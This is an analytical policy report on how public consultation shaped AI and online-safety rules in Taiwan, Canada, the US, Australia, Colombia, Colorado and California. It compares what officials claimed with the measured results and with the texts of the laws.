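Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs says in *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* that it found participants by texting 200,000 random phone numbers. It received 1,760 usable replies, from which the organisers chose people to match the population by age, gender and region. They also recruited about 50 digital professionals through companies and online networks.

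On the afternoon of 23 March, 447 people met online in 44 groups of about ten. Software from Stanford University kept the speaking order, timed each speaker and encouraged quieter members to talk. Participants had a handbook with arguments for and against each option, and each group could send two questions to a panel of experts. The groups discussed whether large platforms should regulate themselves or the government should supervise them more closely. They also discussed how platforms should use AI to analyse false information, protect users from it and raise standards.

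The event was a deliberative poll, in which people answer the same questions before and after the discussion. Unlike the Irish and French members, they don't have to agree on a text. The organisers wrote the proposals, and participants rated them from 0 to 10, with a score of 6 or more counting as support. The last column of the table gives the closest duty that the fraud law later placed on advertising platforms.

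| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in points | Closest duty in the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users label AI-generated content | 89.7% | −2.5 | Label AI-generated likenesses of people in advertisements |
| Platforms detect AI-generated content | about 89% | +2.6 | Have a plan for detecting fraud |
| Platforms suspend users who seriously break information standards | 86.9% | −4.9 | Suspend accounts behind suspected scam advertisements |
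| Government heavily fines platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | 85.5% | −4.4 | Fines for breaking the anti-fraud duties |
| Government suspends AI systems that break the standards | 83.5% | −6.9 | None |
| An independent citizens' group oversees fact-checking | 79.4% | −4.3 | None |
| Platforms disclose their algorithms | 55.6% | −27.5 | Annual report on removed advertisements |

Nearly all the proposals were popular before the discussion, and most lost a little support after it. The discussion seems to have made people more cautious about regulation, although large majorities still wanted it.

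Tang says more than 85% of participants were happy with the package of policies and the other 15% could live with it. The ministry found about 85% support for several separate proposals, but it reported no vote on a package and classed the remaining participants as neutral or opposed.

The participants were also unrepresentative. About 88% had a college education or more, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work, compared with 54% of Taiwan's workforce. The organisers corrected the results for age, gender and region, but this would not remove a bias towards educated people.

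### From the assembly to the law

The cabinet approved a fraud bill on 9 May 2024, 47 days after the assembly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes making major online platforms liable for fraudulent content* (2024). The legislature passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act in July, and the Presidential Office's gazette (2024) published it on 31 July, 130 days after the assembly. The duties to verify and name advertisers began on 1 January 2025, 284 days after the assembly.

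Tang has given different versions of this timeline. In one talk, Tang said advertising rules became law "only two months after" the assembly. In another, Tang said the government sent its bills to the legislature by May and legislators passed them by July, which is correct for the fraud law. The two-month figure roughly fits a separate amendment on electronic signatures, which Tang dates to May.

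The fraud law also covers banks and telecoms companies. The ministry first applied the law's advertising rules to Google, Line, Meta and TikTok. *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, by the law firm Winkler Partners, sets out the platforms' duties. Each platform must check the identity of whoever places an advertisement and whoever pays for it, and must normally show both names. Foreign companies without an office in Taiwan must appoint a legal representative there.

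When the police or the ministry report a suspected scam advertisement, the platform has 24 hours to remove or block it. It must also suspend the advertiser's account and give the police information about it. A platform that fails to do this may have to compensate victims jointly with the scammer. Fines normally range from NT$200,000 to NT$10 million (about $330,000) and are higher for serious violations. In the worst cases, the government can slow or block traffic to the platform.

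### Whether the assembly caused the law

Officials had settled on much of this before the assembly met. In 2023 the legislature tightened the rules on investment advertisements. Platforms had to remove a suspected scam within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000, as Chung and Chung reported in *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts*.

Fraud was also a serious political problem. In early March 2024, the Taipei Times reported, an opposition legislator told Tang that the ministry had failed to control it, citing a rise in cases from 29,500 in 2022 to about 38,000 in 2023. Tang replied by urging legislators to pass the amendments on electronic signatures. On 18 March, five days before the assembly, Taiwan's National Police Agency (2024) announced that the cabinet had called ministries together to draft a law on platforms.

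That same week, in the ministry's *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, Tang told visitors from the think tank that identity checks for political advertisements would extend to all advertisements that year, and that platforms were already liable for some victims' losses. Tang intended to relay the assembly's findings with the message that people across parties already wanted an anti-fraud law, "so please pass it". Four days after the assembly, in *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, Tang was already explaining how the anti-fraud bill defined an advertising platform and why it left out Wikipedia.

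Tang has said that participants discussed mandatory digital signatures, liability for investment scams and slowing connections to TikTok. These are among the most distinctive features of the law, or at least of the bill. But the ministry's published results include no question on any of them. Participants may have discussed them in the small groups, but in that case nobody measured how many agreed.

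The assembly's most likely contribution to the law is the label for AI-generated people, which the ministry says reflects what the public expected. But about 92% of participants supported labels before the discussions began, so the ministry could have learned this from an ordinary opinion poll.

The assembly might instead have helped politically. Tang points out that no party had a majority in the legislature, and believes that evidence of public support persuaded its members. That evidence probably did no harm, but Tang had said in March that all three parties supported the signature amendments and were competing over how soon to require them. The opposition complained that the government had done too little about fraud, so the assembly had little resistance to overcome.

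The assembly's official topic was "information integrity", which includes foreign propaganda as well as scams. Propaganda is the more divisive issue, and the legal scholar Lo Cheng-chung observes in *The Legal Construction and Prospects of the "Quasi-Implementation" Provisions* that Taiwan's laws against foreign disinformation have not advanced as its fraud laws have. This looks like the selection problem, with the assembly getting credit for the part that was going to pass anyway. The best way to check would be to compare the May bill with a draft from before 23 March. On the present evidence, the assembly gave officials some support for a bill they were already writing, and perhaps sped it up.

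### What happened to the scams

Tang's best-known claim is that the scams fell by more than 94%. Tang attributes the figure to "official sources" but describes it differently from one talk to another. In one talk, it is the drop in impersonation scam advertisements in the 12 months after the law took effect. In others, it is the drop in deepfake investment scams, or in deepfake scams in general, during 2025.

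The closest official figure comes from a June 2025 press conference, where the ministry said that fake celebrity advertisements had fallen from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000 (Taipei Times, 2025). That is a fall of about 97%, which the ministry credited to its own AI scanning. The figure covers advertisements, not victims or money, and the count starts two months before the legislature passed the law.

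Scammers can also lower this number by changing their methods. In early 2024, the police noticed that fewer scam pages openly posed as financial celebrities, and more mentioned the celebrity only in the ad's text or after someone clicked on it. A system that looks for famous faces and names could miss many of these.

Other counts fell much less. The table uses figures from the police, from the government's anti-fraud centre as cited in TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025), and from the financial regulator as cited by Chen (2025), a reporter at a financial news site.

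| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake celebrity advertisements per week | over 30,000 (May 2024) | under 1,000 (June 2025) | about −97% |
| Investment fraud cases per day | 186 (December 2024) | 90 (March 2025) | −52% |
| Other fraud cases per day | 314 (December 2024) | 250 (March 2025) | −20% |
| Scam advertisements police reported or took down, per month | about 16,000 (April–June 2024) | about 12,600 (January–May 2025) | about −21% |
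| Investment scam advertisements reported to Meta and Google through the regulator | about 21,800 (January–May 2024) | 23,330 (January–May 2025) | +7% |

The figures in the last two rows depend on how hard officials and the public look, so a rise could mean better reporting. The fall in fraud cases is more impressive because it happened just as the identity checks began. But if advertisements had been the only way to reach victims, cases should have fallen by far more than half. *Competing in the Cognitive Domain*, an article on the wider anti-fraud campaign, reports that losses from online scams also fell by about 50% in the first year.

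The police were also cracking down on fraud at the time. In the first seven months of 2025 they broke up more than 2,000 fraud rings and arrested nearly 16,000 people, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan dismantles 2,000 fraud rings in 7-month crackdown* (2025). Scam calls and texts, which the advertising rules don't cover, fell by 37% that year, according to caller-identification app data reported by Focus Taiwan (2026). The fraud law may have caused some of that decline, because it also places duties on telecoms companies, but those duties had nothing to do with the assembly.

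Tang has called the problem "close to solved", but in September 2026 the ministry was still describing criminals who used AI to mass-produce scams and changed accounts to avoid detection. Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024, according to its figures in *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. The law has probably made scam advertisements harder to run and easier to remove, but scammers are still placing them in large numbers.

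### Enforcement and durability so far

The law has not been repealed, and its main duties on platforms took effect within months, but enforcement took longer. In May 2025 police complained of an "endless loop" in which they reported scam advertisements, Meta removed them and the same ones came back, while the ministry had fined nobody. According to Taiwan News, police had formally asked the ministry in April to penalise Meta over 15 advertisements.

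Meta received the first fine on 22 May, NT$1 million for failing to disclose who was behind two Facebook advertisements. The ministry later fined the company another NT$15 million over 23 cases and called its failure a "major systematic oversight", the Taipei Times reported. A third fine, of NT$2.5 million, came after Taipei's city government reported 1,763 cases. According to TVBS News, 77 of these were advertisements that Meta had removed too late, and the other 1,686 lacked proper information about the advertiser.

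The three fines add up to about $620,000, roughly Meta's revenue every two minutes in 2024. The assembly's participants had already asked the experts whether fines might be smaller than the profits from breaking the rules, and how Taiwan would enforce them against foreign companies. Blocking a platform or making it compensate victims would hurt a company far more than these fines.

Pressure to enforce the law came from the police, an opposition legislator and the city government rather than from the assembly, which had met for one afternoon.

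The law also survived a change of government, although this was an easy test because the new president, Lai Ching-te, belonged to the same party as his predecessor. Lai took office on 20 May 2024, between the cabinet's approval of the bill and the legislature's vote. Tang left the ministry, but the new digital minister was promoting similar measures within days (Taipei Times 2024). The ministry has since extended the rules to Threads, Meta's text-based app, starting in September 2025. A government led by the opposition would probably keep the law too, since opposition politicians have mostly asked for tougher enforcement.

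The ministry weakened its plan somewhat before the rules took effect. Four days after the assembly, Tang said the ministry would make every advertiser use a digital signature issued or approved by the government. Tang thought weaker checks, even a video call in which the advertiser turns their head, were too easy to cheat. In the ministry's final rules on verifying identity, a digital signature is only one option. Platforms can instead use a one-time password, a matching bank account or a video of the advertiser holding an identity document, provided they guard against fakes.

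### Scam advertisements and frontier models

Like Taiwan's law, a rule on frontier AI would bind a handful of very large companies, most of them foreign, that know much more about their systems than the regulator does. Taiwan's rules apply only to platforms above a certain size. The ministry took that idea partly from Britain's Online Safety Act, though the law is largely home-grown.

The politics of regulating frontier AI are very different from those of regulating scam advertisements. No party wants to defend scammers, and a platform can hardly argue in public for its right to run their advertisements. A frontier developer can defend its product as useful and say that a strict rule would hand the market to a competitor. Fraud also has thousands of identifiable victims a month, whereas the worst harms people fear from frontier models may never have happened before, so legislators would have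 to act without angry victims to persuade them.

Taiwan also has more power over advertisements than it would over model development. It can make a platform take down a scam ad within a day, and can cut the platform off from its Taiwanese audience if the platform refuses. Blocking a dangerous model in Taiwan would not stop a company from training it in California.

The assembly did consider one proposal closer to frontier regulation. About 88% of participants wanted the government's AI evaluation centre to test whether language models met standards for information integrity. On 17 April 2024 the ministry discussed this with international AI companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their models. The fraud law passed three months later does not include such a test among the duties it places on platforms.

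## Open consultations on AI in the United States, Australia, Colombia and Canada

Few governments have asked a random sample of residents about AI, as Taiwan did. Governments much more often publish a paper or a list of questions and invite anyone to comment by a deadline. An American agency that proposes a binding rule has to answer serious objections. But many calls for comment on AI concern strategies or reports, such as California's draft report on frontier models, and officials can usually legally disregard the replies.

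### Who replied in three countries

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three of these consultations. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models with weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that anyone can download. Australia's industry department published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI. Colombia's science ministry asked for views on a draft "roadmap" for adopting AI ethically and sustainably.

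| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | February 2024 | June 2023 | January 2024 |
| Days open | 36 | 64 | 8 |
| Written replies | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Replies per million residents | about 1 | about 19 | about 1 |
| Largest group of respondents | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published replies) | Academia (58%) |
| Wait for the government's report or response | about 4 months | about 5 months | 6 days |

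Aaronson and Moreno blame the low turnout mainly on poor publicity. An NTIA official announced the American call in speeches at Washington think tanks. The formal notice contained 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions, most of which respondents skipped. Colombia's ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its call, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. The ministry posted about the call on social media five days before the deadline.

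Australia made more effort, holding roundtables and an online town hall. These drew 549 attendances, more than the number of written submissions, although Aaronson and Moreno could not check who had come. Australians also had a new reason to care, because during the consultation a royal commission reported on "Robodebt", a scheme in which the government had unlawfully used automated calculations to claim back welfare payments.

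Aaronson and Moreno conclude that policy insiders dominated the American replies. That description fits Colombia better, since four in five respondents there listed education, research and innovation among their areas of expertise. In the United States, individuals sent 241 of the 326 comments, 81 of them anonymously, and some described themselves only by occupation, such as "artist". They probably cared more about open models than most people do, but that doesn't make them policy insiders.

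### Judging whether officials listened

Aaronson and Moreno rated the governments on the International Association for Public Participation's scale, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. They added two steps in the middle, acknowledging comments and responding to them. All three governments informed people, consulted them and acknowledged their comments, but none was rated "responsive".

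The evidence is strongest for Colombia. The ministry published its final roadmap six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content as the draft and no changes highlighted. When Aaronson and Moreno asked about this, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated the relevant ones.

Giving Australia the same rating seems harsh. Its government published a response that matched concerns to actions and cited particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. The government also presented a new temporary group of experts as an answer to calls for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno gave the low rating because no government really changed its policy in response to the comments. But Australia had started with a discussion paper rather than a draft policy, so there was no earlier text to compare with the result.

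Australia's later decisions are more discouraging. In September 2024 the government proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, but in December 2025 it dropped the idea of a separate set of rules and decided to rely mainly on existing laws. Any influence the public had on the first response was not enough to preserve the plan.

Published documents can make the public's influence look larger or smaller than it was. Officials can thank the public for ideas they already had, or drop a bad idea after reading a persuasive comment without saying so. According to Aaronson and Moreno, NTIA did not show how the comments had shaped its report. Yet the report advised against restricting open models for the time being, and anonymous commenters had strongly favoured open models. NTIA may have been persuaded by them, or it may have agreed with them from the start. Drafts from before and after the comment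 period would help to show which, as would interviews with the officials who wrote them.

*Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2025) presents the same NTIA consultation as an example of keeping policymaking public. Mulligan was a senior White House technology official at the time, so she is not a detached judge. But the disagreement is partly about which standard to apply, because an agency can run an open process and still fail to tell people what it did with their comments.

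Aaronson and Moreno think the process in all three countries is unlikely to build trust in AI or in the way governments regulate it. This is a prediction, as they did not survey anyone. They cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think a government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation. With expectations that low, governments might not disappoint many people by ignoring the replies. Since almost nobody in these countries took part in the consultations, and probably few others heard about them, they can have had little direct effect on public trust, good or bad.

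### Canada's thirty-day sprint

Canada had already tried and failed to regulate AI. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems, but left the government to decide much of the detail later. Critics complained that ministers had written it without consulting the public. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and the parliamentary session ended. Every other unfinished government bill lapsed too, so the failure does not show that consultation would have saved this one, though a bill with fewer critics might have passed sooner.

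The next government, under Mark Carney, put more emphasis on economic benefits. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced a "sprint" to prepare a new national strategy. He gave an expert task force 30 days to report and the public the same 30 days, from 1 to 31 October 2025, to answer 26 questions. CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026) pointed out that only three of the questions concerned safety and public trust. Another three dealt with security risks and defence, and most of the rest were about research, skills, infrastructure and helping Canadian AI companies grow.

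More than 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter of protest. According to the Centre for Free Expression, one of the signatories, they wanted the government to extend the deadline to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite a survey they considered biased. Citizen Lab (2025) reported that they refused to validate the process, which the letter called a "facade for manufacturing consent for a harmful preordained agenda". Black academics complained separately that the task force had no Black members, and the government then added a Black law student.

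The government did not extend the public's deadline for comments, but it missed its own deadlines for publishing the strategy. Solomon had planned to publish it by the end of 2025, then promised it for the first quarter of 2026, and Carney launched it on 4 June. If the government had accepted the later deadline for comments, it would still have had four months to read them. Public participation did not cause the delay in this case.

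*Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), a summary by ISED, the industry department responsible, counts over 11,300 participants in the sprint, the most in the department's history. That is about 270 per million residents, compared with 19 in Australia. About 83% took part as individuals. However, participants gave about 64,600 answers in total, an average of fewer than six each to the 26 questions. Among the 3,132 who gave a location, under 8% were in Quebec, which has more than a fifth of Canada's population.

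The protesters ran their own "people's consultation" from January to March 2026. It let people write about whatever they thought important and gave them twice as long as the official consultation had. It received 65 submissions in total, according to Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds*. These might represent more than 65 opinions, since a group can submit one paper on behalf of many people. Still, fairer questions and a longer deadline did not bring in the wider public. The official consultation had one advantage, which was that people expected the government to read the results.

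### How officials summarised the answers

ISED used large language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the answers into themes, and people checked the results. This was much faster than having people read every answer, but all four companies had an interest in the strategy, and Cohere's chief AI officer sat on the task force. Alex Kohut, a pollster, told CityNews that some respondents might also have used AI to write their answers, in which case AI would be sorting text written by AI.

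The summary also gave no figures for how many people held each view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* instead counted keywords in the published data. Language about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and language about harms in 34.6%. Productivity, which features early in ISED's summary, appeared in only 21%, compared with 27% for environmental harm. Keyword counts are crude, because someone who writes "privacy" may be worried about it or may think the worry is exaggerated. But they suggest that respondents cared about harms far more than the balance of the questions would imply.

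In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Teresa Scassa notes that the consultation summary becomes milder towards the end. In the body, respondents ask for strict regulation of generative AI and penalties for companies that break the rules. In the conclusion, they agree on certification standards, independent audits and AI literacy, which Scassa considers little more than self-regulation without a legal framework behind them. She calls this a "rather convenient consensus". She slightly overstates the change, since the conclusion also mentions strict liability laws, though it does leave out the penalties.

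Scassa praises the department for publishing the raw answers and the task force's reports, because this let outsiders check its work. Few governments make such criticism this easy. Scassa's colleague Michael Geist ran the task force reports through two language models himself and argued that ISED had made the experts sound more united than they were.

### What the Canadian strategy contained

In the foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the minister claims that the strategy reflects the "voices", "concerns" and "ambitions" of those who took part. Its headline targets are economic. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12%, and hopes that this will help create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031.

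Safety was the fifth of eight themes in the consultation, but protecting Canadians is now the first of the strategy's six "pillars". The government promises an online safety law, work on watermarking AI-generated content and a privacy law that recognises privacy as a fundamental right. It will spend $50 million on expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which studies and tests AI models, and will set up a certification scheme to help people identify trustworthy products. Respondents had asked for certification and for free AI training, which the strategy also provides. The pillar on protection does not mention a successor to the failed AI and Data Act, or penalties for companies whose models are unsafe.

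The comments may have made safety a higher priority, but Solomon would have had good reasons to put protection first even without a consultation. Opinion polls had already shown public support for regulation. In August 2025, 85% of respondents to a Leger poll wanted governments to regulate AI. In November, Kohut's firm found that 60% considered a law on safe and ethical AI a top or very high priority for Solomon, while 24% said the same about removing regulation. In early 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and Solomon summoned the company to discuss safety.

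Reactions to Canada's AI strategy were mixed. In BetaKit's *Canada's AI strategy draws mixed reviews from across tech ecosystem*, Louis Têtu, a task force member and chairman of the AI company Coveo, said the strategy exceeded his expectations. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute, thought it put adoption first and left "the tough stuff" for later. Almost everyone wanted clearer timelines. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* found no dates for the privacy and online safety bills and no detailed discussion of regulation. The Canadian Union of Public Employees said the strategy did too little to protect workers, according to Western Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy*.

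These are the views of companies, experts and organised groups. To find out whether the sprint made the strategy more acceptable to ordinary Canadians, researchers would have to ask people who disliked the result whether knowing about the consultation made any difference. Durability is also hard to judge, because the strategy is mostly promises to spend money and pass laws later.

### American guidance replaced after a year

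The United States offers a better test of whether rules made after public consultation last. In November 2023 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) published draft guidance on how federal agencies should use AI and took comments for about five weeks. The guidance covered the government's own systems, such as software that helps decide who receives a benefit, and placed no direct duties on AI developers. OMB issued the final version in March 2024. Its main safeguards were already in the draft, but OMB gave agencies four more months to adopt them.

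After President Trump took office in January 2025, he ordered OMB to revise the guidance. In April OMB replaced the guidance, which had lasted 371 days, without first publishing a draft for comment.

| Duty on federal agencies | March 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a chief AI officer | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a yearly list of AI uses | Yes | Yes |
| Test important systems and assess their impact before use | Yes | Yes |
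| Monitor systems, train operators and keep human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Offer human review or appeal of harmful decisions | Yes | Yes, where appropriate |
| Seek feedback on important systems | From affected communities and the public | From users and the public, where appropriate |
| Assess fairness separately and reduce discrimination | Yes | No separate duty |
| Tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them | Yes | No |
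| Let people opt out and deal with a human instead | Where practicable | No |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Most of the duties therefore outlasted the document. The new administration kept those that help an agency run its systems competently. It removed several that let individuals make demands of an agency, along with the separate work on discrimination, which it opposed politically.

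Public comment probably did not save the duties that remained. Trump himself had ordered agencies in 2020 to list their AI uses, Congress wrote a similar requirement into law in 2022, and few people oppose testing software before relying on it. The people who commented in 2023 had no part in the revision. Because the policy was guidance rather than a formal rule, OMB could replace it, and drop the right to opt out, without the public justification that the Supreme Court had demanded when the car-safety regulator withdrew its airbag requirement.

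Mulligan and Bamberger call the approach behind the Biden administration's AI policies "durable". The surviving duties partly support this, but the new deadline matters as much as the changes to the text. The deadline for the original safeguards had passed only four months before OMB replaced them, and agencies then had another year to comply. Both versions also let an agency's own chief AI officer waive the safeguards for a particular system, so much of the enforcement depends on officials inside the agency that wants to use it.

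## Colorado and California: two AI laws that needed a second attempt

Colorado's 2024 AI law stayed on the books for almost two years but never took effect. California's governor vetoed the state's first bill on frontier AI. Each state tried again after a working group had studied the problem, and each second bill passed easily. But the second bills also required much less of companies, which may explain their success better than the working groups do.

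### Colorado from 2024 to 2026

Colorado's first law, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It would have required developers, who build or sell these systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess each system's risks, tell people when AI was helping to make a decision about them, and hear appeals.

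The bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator on matching bills that other states could copy. Shortly before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor said he would veto his state's version. According to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024), Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration was among those urging Rodriguez to settle for a task force. Rodriguez went ahead, and the bill passed the House 41–22 and the Senate 28–7. Polis, a former internet entrepreneur, signed it "with reservations" on 17 May 2024 and called for changes before its February 2026 effective date.

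In an open letter on 13 June, 27 days after the signing, Polis, Rodriguez and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They repeated local businesses' worries about its cost, offered a narrower definition of AI and said they were open to delaying its start. Weiser's office had made the opposite complaint that spring, telling legislators the bill had too few safeguards. Colorado had designed the law for itself, but domestic ownership was low from the start because the officials who would have to carry it out had never fully accepted it.

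The legislature had meanwhile created a task force of 26 people, including four legislators, academics, and representatives of several trade associations and of consumer and civil-liberties groups. It met six times between August 2024 and January 2025. At its October meeting it heard from ten companies and business groups and from three presenters on a public-interest panel. The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) found apparent consensus on only "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes", which it did not name. It made no substantive recommendations on the hardest questions, such as whether companies should have a duty of care. Byte Back, a newsletter that covered the final hearing, described a deep division between two coalitions, one from the technology industry and the other from public-interest groups.

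Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the law anyway. On 5 May 2025, Weiser called the bill inadequate and recommended delaying the law if legislators could not improve the bill before the session ended (*Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, 2025). Few of the groups involved supported the bill, and Rodriguez dropped it.

Polis called a special session that August, mainly to fill a budget gap, and put AI on the agenda. Wilson reports in *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state’s AI law* that Rodriguez thought he had a deal on Sunday night, but it had collapsed by Monday morning. Rodriguez blamed the technology industry for rejecting a compromise that consumer groups, educators, unions and other businesses had accepted. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short". Much of the dispute was about joint and several liability,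 which could make either a developer or a deployer pay for all the harm they had caused together. Legislators gave up on settling the details and moved the law's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

In October Polis set up a working group of his own. It met in private for five months, and on 17 March 2026 he announced that its members had unanimously agreed on a framework for a new law. Some of that support was conditional. A trade association whose representative sat in the group wrote in *From pause to progress* (Colorado Politics, 2026) that members could support the text "as written or with targeted changes", and that it had chosen the second option. Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, told The Colorado Sun (2026) that there were "many caveats" behind the yes votes.

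The pressure increased on 9 April, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to strike down the 2024 law. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the law forced companies to speak and to take race and sex into account. The law firm McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains that a magistrate judge halted enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of xAI and Weiser. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

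The new bill, SB 26-189, appeared on 1 May. The House passed it on 9 May, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and Polis signed it on 14 May, three days before the second anniversary of the law it replaced. The public had eight days to read the bill before the House vote and 13 before it became law. The working group's framework had been public since March, but it left the legal wording to be settled.

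### The duties that Colorado removed and kept

| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI | Yes | No |
| Run a risk-management programme (deployers) | Yes | No |
| Assess each system's impact and review it every year (deployers) | Yes | No |
| Report discrimination risks to the attorney general | Yes | No |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI, whatever its purpose | Yes | No |
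| Tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a decision that goes against someone | Yes, in detail | Yes, more simply and within 30 days |
| Let people correct wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Let people ask for human review | Yes | Yes, where commercially reasonable |
| Describe the system's uses and limits to deployers (developers) | Yes | Yes, with less about discrimination |
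| Keep records for three years | Yes | Yes |

The 2024 law would have made companies look for discrimination before it happened, while the 2026 law mostly gives people information and a way to object afterwards. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, but an applicant who receives an explanation of one rejection can't easily tell whether the system rejects older applicants more often than younger ones. The deployer could find out by testing the system, but the 2026 law doesn't require it to.

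This is almost the reverse of what happened to OMB's guidance, which kept its testing duties but lost its rights to notice and an opt-out. Neither kind of duty seems more durable in general.

Some changes made the new law stricter. The attorney general now has to write detailed rules, which were optional before, and developers and deployers cannot use contracts to escape liability for their own discrimination. The working group's framework would have given companies 90 days to correct a violation before they faced a penalty. The legislature reduced this to 60 days, which companies will have until 2030.

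It is less clear whether the new law covers more organisations or fewer. Consumer Finance Monitor points out that it drops exemptions for some businesses that federal agencies regulate. But *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes broad exceptions for health providers and says that most insurers that follow Colorado's existing insurance rules already count as complying with the new law.

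### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's bills dealt instead with the development of frontier models and with catastrophes such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first, SB 1047, in February 2024. It passed the legislature with broad support, despite strong opposition from the technology industry and from prominent Californians in Washington, including Nancy Pelosi.

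Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of whether they were used for something risky. He wanted a law based on evidence about how the technology was developing, and asked a group of experts to help provide that evidence.

The group published a draft report in March 2025. CalMatters, a news site that covers Californian politics, reported that the public could comment until 8 April, about three weeks later. The draft favoured more disclosure by companies, independent evaluation of their models and protection for whistleblowers. It did not support or oppose any particular bill. A trade association praised it, while an advocacy group complained that it mainly told the state to wait and see.

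The group published its final report on 17 June, and Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow it more closely. Legislators narrowed the bill again in early September and passed it that month. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

The table draws mainly on *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill. Both bills used the same computing power threshold of 10^26 calculations in training.

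| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Must contain specified safeguards | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
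| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| New regulator | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power | Required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees | Employees who work on serious risks |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, rising to 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

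For a model that cost $100 million to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so bad publicity would probably hurt the developer more than the fine.

SB 53 still requires things that companies had previously done voluntarily or not at all. Large developers have to explain in a safety plan how they decide whether a model is dangerous, and summarise the results of their assessments whenever they release a model. They also have to send the state summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally. A company may change its safety plan, but has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. One weakness is that developers can reduce what the law requires of them by rewriting their own plans, without a vote in the legislature. A count of repealed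 laws would not include such changes.

### Who took part

The Colorado task force and the two governors' groups were all mainly made up of experts or representatives of organisations.

| | Colorado task force | Colorado governor's group | California working group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | August 2024 to February 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 | September 2024 to June 2025 |
| Members | Legislators, business groups, advocates and academics | AI developers, organisations that use AI, and labour and advocacy groups | Academics and policy experts |
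| What residents could do | Read papers and meeting summaries online | No formal role | Comment on the draft for about three weeks |
| Result | No agreement on the main disputes | Unanimous framework, with caveats | Report that endorsed no bill |

The leaders of California's group were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Polis's group had 18 members, according to The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025), and resembled one that the state's Chamber of Commerce had proposed that August. Consumer Finance Monitor lists legislators among the members, whereas The Denver Post mentions only developers, users of AI, and labour and advocacy groups.

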